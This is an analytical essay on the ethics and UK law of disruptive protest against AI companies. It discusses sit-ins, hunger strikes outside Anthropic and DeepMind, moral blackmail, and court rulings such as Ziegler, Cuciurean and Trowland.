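Emergency access matters most, because blocking it can cause losses that nobody can make up for. At an office, protesters must not chain a door that people inside might need in a fire. If they sit in front of it instead, they can stand up within seconds. On a road, they must not all glue themselves down, and leaving a gap at the front isn't enough. They should choose a road that ambulances can easily avoid, and someone should stay in contact with the emergency services throughout.

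According to a text on the website of Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, nonviolent actions have typically put activists at risk but should not endanger anyone else. It then raises the question of whether the scale of the climate emergency changes this. People who fear extinction from AI may be even more tempted to make an exception. Lai argues that protesters should put only themselves in harm's way. Endangering patients is also hardly ever necessary, however grave the threat, because a sit-in that lets ambulances through gets nearly as much attention as one that blocks them.

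A protest should also be short, because longer delays cause more serious kinds of harm to bystanders. Most people held up for 20 minutes are only late, but after several hours some have lost a day's pay, missed an appointment they waited months for, run out of medicine, or been unable to collect a child.

The best place for a protest is one where almost everyone it obstructs works for the company. An entrance that only the company uses is better than a shared lobby, and a shared lobby is better than a road. As Bamford's observation suggests, protesters may worry that nobody will notice them there. Stop AI's sit-in at OpenAI obstructed hardly anyone and still made the news in several countries, though much of the coverage came only after Kaufmyn's conviction and jail sentence.

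Finally, protesters should give warning. If Stop AI announces a sit-in, couriers can deliver earlier, other tenants can use another door and hospitals can plan their routes. The company may also tell its staff to work from home, which would defeat a blockade meant to stop their research. But helping bystanders avoid the blockade doesn't weaken it, because it doesn't depend on making them late. If a group keeps secret which road it will block so that drivers can't avoid it, its protest does depend on inconveniencing them.

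## Does it matter if protesters bear the cost themselves?

Protesters can spare bystanders most of the harm by making themselves suffer instead. On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, who had earlier helped to block OpenAI's doors, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. He set up a chalkboard that read "Stop the Race to General Intelligence!", according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). General intelligence here means AI that can do roughly whatever people can do.

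Reichstadter took water, vitamins and electrolytes but no calories. The SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* lists his three demands: that Anthropic stop endangering lives, that it use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. On the first day, Reichstadter gave the lobby's security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting, and he said he would fast until he got one. About two weeks later, the company had not responded publicly. He told Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, that he wanted the company either to stop work or to give him an explanation. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that he ended the fast after 30 days.

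Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI safety researcher, began a fast outside Google DeepMind's London offices on 5 September. Denys Sheremet, who had dropped out of a master's degree in AI, travelled from Amsterdam and joined him two days later. Trazzi's single demand was that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, say publicly that the company would stop developing its most advanced models if all the other major AI companies in the West and China did the same. He told Waite (2025), in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*, that he had looked for something Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks. By the fourth day, climbing stairs tired him. After about a week he fainted, and he stopped on the recommendation of two doctors. Sheremet continued for a while but had also stopped by the time Reichstadter did.

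As far as the press reported, none of the three got what he asked for. Trazzi still thinks the London fast was worthwhile. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, he mentions press coverage and support from DeepMind employees.

A year later, on 23 November 2026, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began another fast outside Anthropic, this time against recursive self-improvement. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he listed eight conditions, any one of which would end it. He would stop, for example, if Anthropic halted all its AI research and put at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty, or if it put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on every product. He would also stop if his health fell below limits he had set, or if he found a better use for his time. A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned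 four days. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that Callender was on his tenth day on 2 December.

### Why a fast seems easy to justify

Reichstadter sat on the pavement during his hunger strike and obstructed nobody. Apart from the hunger strike, this was roughly the protest that police had offered Stop AI in February 2025. The main harm fell on him, and he chose it. Someone who freely accepts a loss can't complain that another person wronged him by imposing it, so his loss doesn't need the extra margin that a courier's does.

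To see how much this matters, suppose a month's fast costs the striker $30,000, counting lost time, damage to his health and a small risk of death, and costs other people $2,000, mostly in medical care. If we apply the strict multiplier of 100 only to other people's losses, the fast needs an expected benefit of

(1 × 30,000) + (100 × 2,000) = $230,000

compared with $5 million for the imaginary two-hour blockade. It would have to lower the probability of extinction by about one in 350 billion, instead of one in 16 billion. Yet the total harm, $32,000, isn't far below the blockade's $50,000. The fast is easier to justify mostly because of who bears the harm.

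We should count the $30,000 if we are asking whether the fast does more good than harm, but not if we are asking whether the striker wrongs anyone. These questions can have different answers because a striker can ruin his health for nothing without wronging anybody.

The fasts are also evidence about whether blockades are necessary. Reichstadter got international coverage from the pavement, which weakens any claim by Stop AI that nobody would have noticed its members there. But he had to go hungry for a month to get it, and requiring protesters to starve before they may delay anyone for 20 minutes would be very demanding. A defender may have to accept some extra harm to spare innocent people, but probably not harm so much greater than what those people would suffer. Reichstadter didn't treat his fast as a substitute for obstruction, since on day nine he was urging people to lock the companies'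 doors.

### Who else pays?

A fast always affects people other than the person fasting. Reichstadter said that Anthropic was endangering his children's lives, but a long fast also endangers their father. Relatives may spend weeks afraid that he will collapse, and they can't end the fast by meeting his demands. Doctors have to advise someone who is deliberately making himself ill. Employees walk past him every morning, and Waite saw many of them keep their eyes on the floor, though people hardly seem to have a right to avoid that kind of discomfort.

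Imitation is a more serious worry. Reichstadter's fast inspired Trazzi's, and Sheremet then joined Trazzi. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who sat with Reichstadter, told the SF Standard that she might start a fast too. Trazzi replied "That's the goal" when Waite asked him whether more people would risk their bodies or freedom.

One commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the fast was closer to delusional self-harm than to legitimate protest. They expected it to reach few people who weren't already sympathetic, and reported the post to the moderators because attention might encourage others to copy the fast. Another commenter replied that people on the forum were too quick to dismiss such tactics, but was unsure whether the evidence on large nonviolent protests extended to hunger strikes.

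If a healthy adult who understands the danger copies a fast, most of the added cost is also self-imposed. This is much less clear for someone who is suicidal or has an eating disorder. If a fast leads one such person to stop eating, and he has a one in 100 chance of dying, the expected cost at $10 million a life is $100,000. That is more than three times what the original striker took on, and the person's illness may have kept him from choosing freely.

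The unilateralist's curse applies here too, since people who decide alone to go on hunger strike may be those who most overrate the danger from AI or the usefulness of a strike. Friends who share their fear are well placed to check their reasoning because they can question the plan without dismissing the cause. Strikers can also make their example less dangerous to copy by publishing a time limit, as Parker did, or by stopping when doctors tell them to, as Trazzi did.

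### Moral blackmail

A hunger strike can also put unfair pressure on the person it targets. The philosopher Simon Keller calls one kind moral blackmail, which means putting someone in a position where they must either do what you want or do something wrong. Lai adapts two of Keller's examples. In one, you refuse to look after my dog while I'm on holiday, so I leave it on your doorstep, knowing you think it's wrong to let a dog die. In the other, an official cuts teachers' pay just before the exams because he knows they won't strike when their students need them most.

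Moral blackmail is unpleasant in a way that ordinary threats are not, because it works only on people who care about doing right and rewards the person who exploits them. If Amodei has a conscience, a man on hunger strike outside his office puts more pressure on him than on a colleague who doesn't care.

But a hunger striker, unlike the dog, can eat whenever he likes. An executive who refuses his demand doesn't starve him, and nobody has to do whatever an adult demands in return for not harming himself. If Anthropic's research were otherwise permissible, it would not become wrong merely because Reichstadter refused to eat until it stopped.

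A small demand is harder to refuse, because if half an hour's conversation would save a man's life, refusing it could well be wrong. So Reichstadter's demand for a meeting, which seems the most reasonable thing he asked for, fits the pattern of moral blackmail better than his demand that the company give up its main business. Amodei could answer that if he met one hunger striker, others would learn that starving gets them a meeting. A policy of not giving in protects him, and perhaps also people who might otherwise go on hunger strike.

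The pressure a hunger strike creates also depends on how far the striker will go. Under his health limits, Callender plans to stop before he is in grave danger, so Anthropic can refuse him without expecting him to die. This makes his fast less like blackmail, and probably less forceful.

Some of the pressure a hunger strike puts on a company is on its reputation rather than its conscience. Callender said it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to fast for more than 40 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. Boycotts apply similar pressure, and most people accept them when the complaint is honest.

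### When is the pressure acceptable?

Lai writes about sit-ins, blockades and lock-ons, in which activists attach themselves to machinery or doors. These protests also work partly through other people's consciences. In Queensland, members of Stop Adani locked themselves to railway tracks, so a coal train could continue only by running them over. In Washington, anti-abortion activists chained themselves together inside a clinic, so anyone who forced a way through might injure them. Lai thinks only the second protest was moral blackmail, though the tactics are nearly the same.

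The two cases differ in what the targets should have been doing anyway. Lai assumes that abortion is permissible and that exporting coal is not. The patients and staff had done nothing wrong by entering the clinic, and the activists left them no permissible way in. The mining company already had a duty to stop the trains, and people on the tracks only gave it another reason. The test is therefore whether the protest gives the target another reason to do what it already has decisive reason to do.

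A protest that passes this test must also meet two other conditions. First, protesters may endanger only themselves. Tying kidnapped strangers to the tracks would also give the mining company another reason to stop, but it would obviously be wrong. Second, the goal must be worth the disruption. Chaining yourself to a colleague's door until he apologizes for a curt email would be wrong even if he owed you the apology.

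One might object that even justified protesters of this kind disrespect the company, because they make it stop for reasons its managers don't accept. Lai replies that coercing a coal company may be permissible anyway, and that activists on the tracks are less coercive than people who wreck its equipment. They leave the managers with the moral question of whether to continue when somebody will get hurt, which is the question the activists want them to consider about coal.

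Lai is less favourable to protesters who block roads. When Extinction Rebellion stops traffic, it puts pressure on both the government and drivers. If the government already has a duty to act on climate change, the protest adds to its reasons to act and is not blackmail. Drivers, however, must either wait or run somebody over, and an average driver has no power to grant what the protesters want. Lai calls this "a standard case of moral blackmail".

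Protesters might escape this verdict if others have a duty to listen to them, but Lai thinks the duty may not arise when protesters have been careless about the truth, for instance by not trying to inform themselves. A road blockade based on Stop AI's claim of a 99 per cent chance of extinction would be hard to defend in this way, because the group could easily have learned how few experts agree. Passers-by can walk past a hunger striker without making him worse off, so they are not in the same position as the drivers.

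### What if people disagree about whether the company should stop?

For AI, the test depends on whether developing more powerful models is permissible, which is the question in dispute. If Anthropic ought to stop developing them, a fast or even a sit-in at its door gives it more reason to stop. If its work is permissible, the researchers at a blocked door are in the same position as the patients at the clinic. The two sides will reach opposite verdicts, each applying the test correctly given its own view of the work. Lai accepts that the morality of peaceful, self-sacrificing protest depends heavily on its content.

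We can apply the test without waiting to find out whether AI is dangerous. A risk can give a company decisive reason to stop, just as a driver should stop at a blind junction even if no car is coming. But people who agree on the risk may still disagree about what it requires. Bostrom and *The Economics of p(doom)*, for example, differ on how much risk is worth taking.

Protesters can reduce the problem by choosing a demand that the company ought to meet on almost any view. Someone who thinks Anthropic's work is safe could still agree that Amodei owes the public an explanation of the risk, though not necessarily a private meeting with everyone who wants one. There is also a case for Callender's warning label, since TechSpot reports that Anthropic had warned investors of the same possibility in its prospectus before selling shares. Customers seem to have as much reason as investors to hear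 about that danger, although the company could reasonably choose its own wording. Because Callender would accept any one of his conditions, Anthropic could satisfy him without shutting down its research.

Trazzi's conditional demand addresses the usual excuse that a company can't stop while its rivals carry on. An executive who keeps going only for that reason should be willing to say that he would stop if his rivals did. Hassabis had also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Sheremet argued that Hassabis's actions should match it. But the demand isn't neutral, because someone who expects advanced AI to save millions of lives would want DeepMind to continue even if everyone else stopped.

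People with the opposite fear can use the same tactic. Suppose a woman whose father is dying fasts outside the office of a regulator who has delayed a medical AI system. She is as sincere as Reichstadter and takes the same risk with her health. Whether she is blackmailing the regulator depends on whether the delay is justified, and her fast is not evidence either way.

### Is suffering evidence of anything?

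Before her seven days in jail, Wynd Kaufmyn told reporters she was willing to go because she wanted to "sound the alarm", according to IBTimes UK. Stuart Russell said she had stood up for her beliefs and was being punished for it. Many people think better of a lawbreaker who accepts the penalty openly than of one who runs away.

Suffering is good evidence of sincerity. Suppose a passer-by thinks a protester is as likely to be pretending as to be sincere. If one sincere protester in 100 would fast for a month, but only one pretender in 10,000 would, then a month's fast makes it about 99 per cent likely that the protester is sincere. This evidence can matter when the public suspects that talk of extinction is only meant to advertise how powerful the technology is. It is weaker if hunger strikers have other motives. The sceptical commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that a fast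 might be meant to show loyalty to radical friends.

Protesters' willingness to suffer for a belief is much weaker evidence that the belief is true than that they hold it sincerely. The activists on the railway tracks and those in the clinic all risked injury, and on Lai's assumptions one group was right and the other wrong. A fast would be evidence of danger from AI only if people were more likely to fast when the danger was real.

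A protester's sacrifice could be slight evidence of the danger if the protester has relevant knowledge. Suppose a passer-by puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, and thinks a former AI researcher such as Trazzi is twice as likely to become convinced of the danger if it exists than if it does not. Learning that he is convinced should then raise her estimate to about 18 per cent. But she could have reached that figure by believing him when he first told her, so the fast can only remove her doubt that he means it. She should also consider the many researchers who know as much as he does and are not convinced, because they are unlikely to fast to show it and are therefore easier to overlook.

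Accepting jail also doesn't compensate the people a blockade harms. If a courier loses $100 because of a blockade, she is still $100 poorer after the protester has served a week in jail. The city also has to pay for the cell, so punishment adds to the total cost. Punishment may make up for this by drawing attention to the cause, as Kaufmyn's sentence did, but then the benefit comes from the publicity rather than the suffering.

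The prospect of jail is also useful because it discourages people from blocking doors over trivial complaints. Someone willing to obstruct an office for an afternoon might reconsider if it meant a week in jail. But whether people accept that risk depends on how strongly they feel and how much they have to lose. A retired teacher can serve a week more easily than a single parent who would lose her job, even if the parent has a better case.

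## How do British courts weigh obstruction against the right to protest?

A protester who chained the door of an AI company in London would probably need a different defence from Kaufmyn's plea of necessity, which depended on the danger she feared. Protesters in England and Wales usually rely instead on their rights to free expression and peaceful assembly, and judges then look mainly at the obstruction. Both rights come from the European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply under the Human Rights Act 1998.

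### Articles 10 and 11

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, and Article 11 protects peaceful assembly. A government may restrict either right if the restriction has a basis in law and is "necessary in a democratic society" for an aim such as public safety, preventing crime or protecting other people's rights.

Judges normally ask five questions, which the Court of Appeal's *Julian Roger Hallam & Ors v R* (2025) sets out. Does the right apply? Has the state interfered with it? Did the law allow the interference? Did the interference have a legitimate aim? Was it necessary, meaning proportionate? In protest cases, the argument is mostly about proportionality, which has four stages of its own:

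1. Is the aim important enough to justify interfering with the right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
3. Could a less restrictive measure achieve the aim?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the protesters' rights and everyone else's interests?

Suppose police arrest people sitting in a road. Reopening a road is usually a good enough reason to interfere with a protest, and removing the protesters reopens it. But if officers could easily have sent the traffic down the next street for an hour, the arrests may fail at the third stage. If the arrests pass that stage, a judge still has to weigh the drivers' delay against the loss to the protesters.

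British judges assess proportionality by comparing what the state does to a protester with what the state hopes to achieve by it, whereas McMahan's test compares the harm the protester does with the harm she hopes to prevent. A judge would therefore treat extinction from AI as the subject of the protester's speech, rather than as a harm to weigh. An arrest, a conviction and a sentence are separate interferences with the protester's rights, so a judge can find that a conviction was justified but that the prison term was too long.

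### The camp at St Paul's

The factors that judges weigh in the final balance come largely from *City of London v Samede* (2012), in which the City of London sought to remove an Occupy London protest camp near St Paul's Cathedral. Mr Justice Lindblom ruled for the City in the High Court, and the Court of Appeal refused the protesters permission to appeal. Police began clearing the camp shortly after midnight on 28 February 2012, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Occupy London loses final eviction court challenge* (2012).

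The Human Rights Law Centre's *Court of Appeal finds interference with Occupy London protesters' rights* quotes the factors that the appeal judges identified:

- how far the protest would break domestic law if it continued;
- how important the exact location is to the protesters;
- how long the protest lasts;
- how fully the protesters occupy the land;
- how much they actually interfere with other people's rights, including the landowner's.

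A judge can assess all of these without having an opinion about banks or inequality. Local Government Lawyer's *City of London wins High Court battle* reports that Lindblom had insisted it was not for him to give views on the substance of the protest or to judge how well it had spread its message, because the High Court is a court of law, "not of policy, opinion or politics".

The Master of the Rolls, who presided over the appeal, relaxed this a little, but the merits of a cause remained "off the table", according to Garden Court North Chambers' *What about the merits?* The appeal judges accepted that political speech deserves more protection than gossip, and that Occupy's concerns were of great political importance. But they thought this would rarely make much difference, because otherwise judges would give the most protection to opinions they shared.

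### Ninety minutes on the road to an arms fair

The UK Supreme Court's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Ziegler & others* (2021) is the case most favourable to people who deliberately block things. According to the judgment, opponents of the arms trade tried to disrupt deliveries to an arms fair at the Excel Centre in east London in September 2017. They lay down in the middle of one side of an approach road and attached their arms to bars inside hollow "lock boxes". Police tried to persuade them to leave and then arrested them, but needed about 90 minutes to take the boxes apart and remove the protesters.

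Prosecutors charged the protesters with obstructing a highway "without lawful authority or excuse" under the Highways Act 1980. A district judge acquitted them, the High Court reversed the acquittals, and in June 2021 the Supreme Court restored the acquittals by three votes to two.

The majority reasoned that courts must read the word "excuse" in a way that respects the Convention. If the state's interference with the protest was disproportionate, the protesters had a lawful excuse and committed no offence. This can be true even when they deliberately obstruct other people and the effect is more than minimal, although courts weigh both the extent of the disruption and the intention behind it.

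Several facts helped the protesters. They were peaceful, caused no disorder and committed no other offence. They aimed at vehicles heading for the fair, left part of the road open and blocked the road for only 90 to 100 minutes. Under Singer and Skladany's principle, it also matters whom a protest inconveniences and whether the activists try to limit the trouble. It was enough for the judges that the protesters had chosen vehicles connected with what they opposed, so the court did not have to decide whether arms dealers are liable to lose anything.

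The ruling was narrow because the majority asked only whether the district judge had made a legal error or reached a conclusion that no reasonable court could reach. A different judge might have convicted on the same facts, and an appeal court might have had to accept that decision too. The two judges in the minority thought the district judge's assessment was flawed and would have sent the case back for more fact-finding.

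The High Court had earlier criticised the district judge for mentioning the protesters' long-standing opposition to the arms trade. Garden Court North Chambers quotes the High Court as saying this came "perilously close to expressing approval" of their views, which a neutral court should not do.

### The retreat from *Ziegler*

Three decisions in 2022 limited how often courts have to do this weighing, starting with *DPP v Cuciurean* in March. Elliott Cuciurean had occupied a tunnel on land meant for the HS2 railway, and prosecutors charged him with aggravated trespass (trespassing in order to obstruct or disrupt a lawful activity). The trial judge acquitted him, finding that a conviction would be disproportionate. The High Court held that *Ziegler* did not require a separate proportionality test for every protest offence. It reasoned that Parliament had already struck the balance when it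 defined aggravated trespass, so a conviction was proportionate if prosecutors proved the elements of the offence.

Protesters in Bristol pulled down a statue of Edward Colston, a slave trader, and threw it into the harbour. A jury acquitted four people of criminal damage, and the Attorney General asked the Court of Appeal to clarify the law for future cases. In September 2022, the court held that the European Convention on Human Rights does not protect violent protest, and that violence can include damage to property. It also held that courts need not normally weigh protesters' rights before convicting them of causing significant damage, even if they caused it without violence.

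The Court of Appeal later applied this distinction to two people who threw soup at van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in October 2022. It decided that their act was shocking but not violent, so Articles 10 and 11 still applied. The BBC's *JSO co-founder's sentence reduced by appeal court* reports that the judges nevertheless dismissed both appeals. The two kept their prison terms of 24 and 20 months.

The third decision concerned a bill to create safe access zones around abortion clinics in Northern Ireland. The bill would criminalise certain acts in those zones, such as trying to influence a patient, and contained no defence of reasonable excuse. In December 2022 the Supreme Court held that the bill was compatible with the Convention. A legislature may therefore set the balance in a general rule instead of leaving courts to decide it for each protester.

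Parsons calls this change "the retreat from Ziegler" in *Examining protestors rights*. It means that the weight a court gives to protesters' rights depends heavily on which offence prosecutors choose. Obstructing a highway can be excused, so the court has to weigh the protesters' rights before convicting. Aggravated trespass has no such defence, so those rights may matter only at sentencing.

### The 2022 and 2023 Acts

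Parliament has also created new offences, including public nuisance under section 78 of the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022. A person commits this offence by intentionally or recklessly causing or risking serious harm to a section of the public, or by obstructing people in exercising a right that everyone has, such as using a road. Serious harm includes serious annoyance and serious inconvenience, but the Court of Appeal noted in *R v Trowland & Decker* (2023) that an obstruction of a public right does not have to be serious. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, though defendants have a defence if they prove they had a reasonable excuse. The Act also made obstructing a highway punishable by imprisonment, where previously it carried only a fine.

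The Public Order Act 2023 made "locking on" an offence. It covers people who attach themselves to something, or attach one object to another, if this could seriously disrupt two or more people or an organisation and they intend that disruption or are reckless about it. They too can plead a reasonable excuse. A chain on an office door would easily fit the definition, as would the lock boxes in *Ziegler*. The Supreme Court counted in those protesters' favour that they had committed no other offence, but people who did the same today would probably be committing two.

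Police may impose conditions on a march or an assembly if they expect it to cause serious disruption to the life of the community. In 2023 the home secretary made regulations that let police treat any disruption that was "more than minor" as serious. The civil liberties group Liberty challenged the regulations, and in May 2025 the Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that they were unlawful, because a disruption can be more than minor without being serious. The ruling did not help people accused of locking on, because Parliament itself had written a similarly low standard for that offence into the Public Order Act 2023, and judges can't strike down an Act as they can regulations.

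In July 2026 the UK Supreme Court narrowed the offence of public nuisance in *R v McCafferty and others* (2026), a case very like an office blockade. On 8 September 2022, six members of the group Animal Rebellion chained or glued themselves in front of the entrance to a Müller dairy works near Droitwich. According to the judgment, no vehicle could get in or out for about four hours, and workers who had finished a night shift could not drive home.

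The judges ordered the acquittal of all six because the road to the dairy was private. Employees and suppliers had permission to use it, but the public had no right to, and the prosecution had relied only on the obstruction of a public right. The judges noted that the prosecution could instead have argued that the protesters caused serious inconvenience.

The outcome did not depend on whether the blockade was worth the disruption it caused. Whoever owns the road, a night worker who can't get home loses the same hours and, on McMahan's view, has an equally strong complaint against the protesters.

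### A bridge and a motorway

Judges have set out the harm caused by disruption in most detail when sentencing climate activists. In the early hours of 17 October 2022, Morgan Trowland and Marcus Decker of Just Stop Oil climbed the Queen Elizabeth II bridge, which carries the M25 motorway over the Thames at Dartford. They hung a banner and stayed there in hammocks. Between 7 and 10 November, police arrested 45 people who had climbed, or tried to climb, gantries over the M25 in a protest that Roger Hallam and others had organised. The averages in the table are the total delay divided by the number of vehicles.

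| | Dartford, October 2022 | M25, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Bridge closed for about 40 hours | Four successive days |
| Vehicles delayed | At least 564,942 | 708,523 |
| Total delay | At least 60,547 hours | 50,856 hours |
| Average delay per vehicle | 6.4 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| Estimated economic cost | About £917,000 | £769,966 |

Both cost estimates work out at about £15 per hour of delay, and they leave a lot out. The Dartford figures exclude local roads, which were also badly congested. Policing the M25 protests cost the Metropolitan Police more than £1 million, and five other forces were involved.

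The averages are also misleading. A six-minute delay is trivial, but at 8.30 on the first morning the delay at Dartford was about two hours. As well as the totals, the trial judge considered statements from people who had missed funerals or medical appointments or lost wages, and from a business that had lost around £25,000. Anyone who doubts that small losses add up could still object to these larger ones.

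| | Sentence at trial | After appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Trowland | 3 years | 3 years |
| Marcus Decker | 2 years 7 months | 2 years 7 months |
| Roger Hallam | 5 years | 4 years |
| Daniel Shaw | 4 years | 3 years |
| Louise Lancaster | 4 years | 3 years |
| Lucia Whittaker de Abreu | 4 years | 2 years 6 months |
| Cressida Gethin | 4 years | 2 years 6 months |

Human Rights Watch has complained that British protesters are receiving multi-year prison terms for nonviolent acts such as attending planning meetings, as Quinn reports in *Right to protest 'crisis' in UK after Governments rolled back protections*. Hallam and his four co-defendants spoke at a planning meeting on Zoom, but the trial judge also found that they were key organisers, that Lancaster had rented a safe house and bought equipment, and that police had arrested two of them dressed to climb. The sentences are still very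 long for people who hurt nobody. In Trowland's case, the prosecution accepted that the sentences would probably have been manifestly excessive without the need to deter others.

### What is a good motive worth?

The Court of Appeal accepts that a conscientious motive can make an offender less culpable. In *Trowland*, it reasoned that a lighter sentence may be enough to stop an otherwise law-abiding person with a cause from breaking the law again, and that a protester who shows a "sense of proportion" by avoiding excessive inconvenience may expect some restraint from the court in return. The reduction gets smaller as the protest becomes more extreme.

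The trial judge reduced Trowland's sentence from four years to three for mitigation, mainly because Trowland had acted from conscience. The appeal judges called the reduction "arguably generous", since he and his co-defendant had set out to cause as much disruption as possible.

Hallam's trial judge gave his group no reduction for motive, which the Court of Appeal said was a mistake. A conscientious motive must reduce the sentence in all but the most extreme cases, though the judge need not specify by how much. The court cut Hallam's sentence by a year, but not only because of his motive. It also cited the fact that he had never before received an immediate prison sentence, the principle that a sentence should be as short as the seriousness of the offence allows, and its wish to avoid ever-longer terms. It cut Gethin's sentence by more because she was only 20 at the time.

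The courts treat a protester's motive as good if it is sincere, whether or not the protester is right. The judges accepted that all the defendants sincerely wanted to communicate their views on climate change. They didn't ask whether a ban on new oil licences would prevent enough harm to outweigh 60,547 hours in traffic.

When the Court of Appeal called the bridge protest "totally disproportionate", it probably meant disproportionate to what the two men needed to do to get their message across. The court also said that judges must not evaluate the merit of a cause, and it is hard to see how anyone could weigh 40 hours of disruption against climate change without a view on how bad climate change is. It noted that Trowland was content to negotiate his descent once he thought he had reached his audience in the media, and it agreed that the men had stayed for far longer than was proportionate.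 On this reading, a protester may disrupt people roughly as much as it takes to be heard, however large or small the danger.

### Why won't judges weigh the cause?

Judicial neutrality protects protesters from judges who dislike them. Two large marches from opposite sides of politics went through central London at the same time on 16 May 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *New UK Law Includes Stifling New Protest Measures* (2026). If judges gave more freedom to the side they thought was right, a marcher's rights would depend on which judge she got. People who want to slow AI down and people who want to speed it up may both believe that millions of lives depend on their cause. A neutral judge can treat a sit-in by either group the same way.

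The courts' neutrality also removes a reason for protesters to exaggerate. If judges allowed more disruption for graver fears, a group that put the chance of extinction at 99 per cent could disrupt more than one that put it at 5 per cent. Judges would also have to decide whose estimate was reasonable, which AI researchers have not managed to do.

Judges can be criticised for measuring the costs of a protest but ignoring its possible benefits. In this report's terms, they measure C carefully and hardly consider d × L. They would give some extra weight to the importance of the subject, but would otherwise treat a blockade that had a real chance of preventing a disaster much like an equally disruptive one about parking charges.

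Sentencing law adds to this imbalance because it counts harm that protesters intended as well as harm they caused. Hallam hoped to bring the whole motorway network to a standstill and failed, but the trial judge still considered what gridlock could have done to food supplies and public order. Judges therefore consider disasters that never happened, but only if the protesters would have caused them. A fair defence of this is that Hallam's intentions were on a recording of the Zoom call, whereas the court could only have guessed at his protest's effect on the climate.

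Judges assess evidence about risk in other cases, such as those about whether a chemical caused an illness, so inexperience with it is a poor reason for neutrality. A better reason is the *Schoon* court's point that a protest rarely removes a danger by itself. English law has a separate, narrow defence for people who respond to an immediate threat to life, but a judge estimating the benefit of blockading an AI company would have to predict how politicians and the public would react.

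The courts aren't completely neutral about protesters' views. In *Trowland*, the Court of Appeal repeated that it may be relevant if those views concern "important and substantive issues". But a judge can apply this test without estimating probabilities. A judge who puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at 1 per cent could accept that the issue is important, and raising that estimate to 50 per cent would hardly make it a more suitable subject for protest.

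The judge who tried the climate activist Roger Hallam said there was a consensus, among scientists and in society, that climate change is man-made and requires action. He still refused to reduce the sentences. AI protesters have no such consensus behind them, and even if they did, they couldn't expect it to help them much in court.

### A two-hour blockade in London

If 20 people sit down outside an AI company's London office at 8.30 on a weekday morning and keep 300 people out for two hours, they cause 600 hours of delay in total. That is about a hundredth of the delay at Dartford, although each person kept out waits far longer than the average driver did.

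If the protesters sit on a public street, prosecutors could charge them with obstructing a highway, and *Ziegler* would apply. The protesters would have a reasonable chance of acquittal because they are peaceful, they are targeting the company they object to at the site where it does the work they oppose, and their two hours is not much longer than the 90 to 100 minutes in *Ziegler*. Their chances would improve if they left part of the pavement clear and let people leave the building. Their case would be weaker if they came mainly to stop the company's work, because the judges in *Trowland* gave less protection to protests whose central aim is disruption than to those that cause it as a side effect.

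Who owns the ground could matter more than any of this. Many London offices stand on private estates. If this one does, and the protesters stay after the owner tells them to leave, prosecutors could charge them with aggravated trespass. After *Cuciurean*, the court would not ask whether a conviction was proportionate. But *McCafferty* would protect them from a charge of obstructing a public right, which carries up to ten years in prison.

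The legal protection for protest fits badly with what protesters owe to bystanders. Blocking an entrance that only the company uses affects bystanders least, but the entrance is likely to be on private land, where protesters have less protection under the Convention. Protesters have a better defence on a public street, but they obstruct more bystanders there.

Protesters would be in a worse legal position if they chained a building's doors. They could be charged with locking on, and a judge would have to consider the danger to anyone inside if a fire broke out. They would have to show a reasonable excuse for using chains when sitting in front of the doors would have made the same point.

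If the court did convict them, it would probably be lenient towards first-time offenders. Courts fined Trowland £50 for stopping a lorry for about four hours in April 2022, and £200 for spending seven hours on top of a fuel tanker that same month. This was before the 2022 Act raised the maximum penalty for obstructing a highway, so a court might be stricter now. It would certainly be stricter with people who kept obstructing roads. Trowland was already on bail for four other protests when he climbed the bridge, and the judges treated that as a serious aggravating factor.

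None of these predictions depends on how likely AI is to kill everyone. Testimony from Stuart Russell might help the protesters show that their fear was sincere and the subject important, but a judge could accept both points without it. Whether he put the risk at 1 per cent or 50 per cent would make little difference to the verdict.

### What if they come back every week?

Groups such as Stop AI plan to protest repeatedly at the same place. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April according to Legal 500's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026), lets police restrict a protest because of the "cumulative disruption" that protests have caused in an area. This power was not yet in force when two marches took place in London on 16 May.

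The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, argued that large, repeated protests can make people, particularly religious communities, afraid to leave their homes. Christian Today's *Faith leaders argue law change would undermine right to protest* reports that she was referring to the fear that frequent pro-Palestinian marches had caused among British Jews. She is right that burdens accumulate, and a court that looked at each blockade separately would overlook the total burden on, for example, a dentist who loses every Monday morning to blockades.

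But Human Rights Watch points out that the Act doesn't define "an area" or require the earlier protests to have any connection with the one that police restrict. Police could therefore limit an AI protest because an anti-war march caused delays a few days before, even though the AI protesters could not have prevented those delays.

Critics also object that protests succeed through repetition. LabourList's *Protest is a precious democratic freedom* (2026), by a campaigner who led protests against all-white South African sports teams from 1969, argues that no movement has brought about change through a single demonstration. If that is right, then when police add up the disruption from a whole campaign, they count all the harm it does while nobody in the process considers what it might achieve. Nobody considered what a single blockade might achieve either, but the omission matters more for a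 campaign, which is much more likely to persuade a government.
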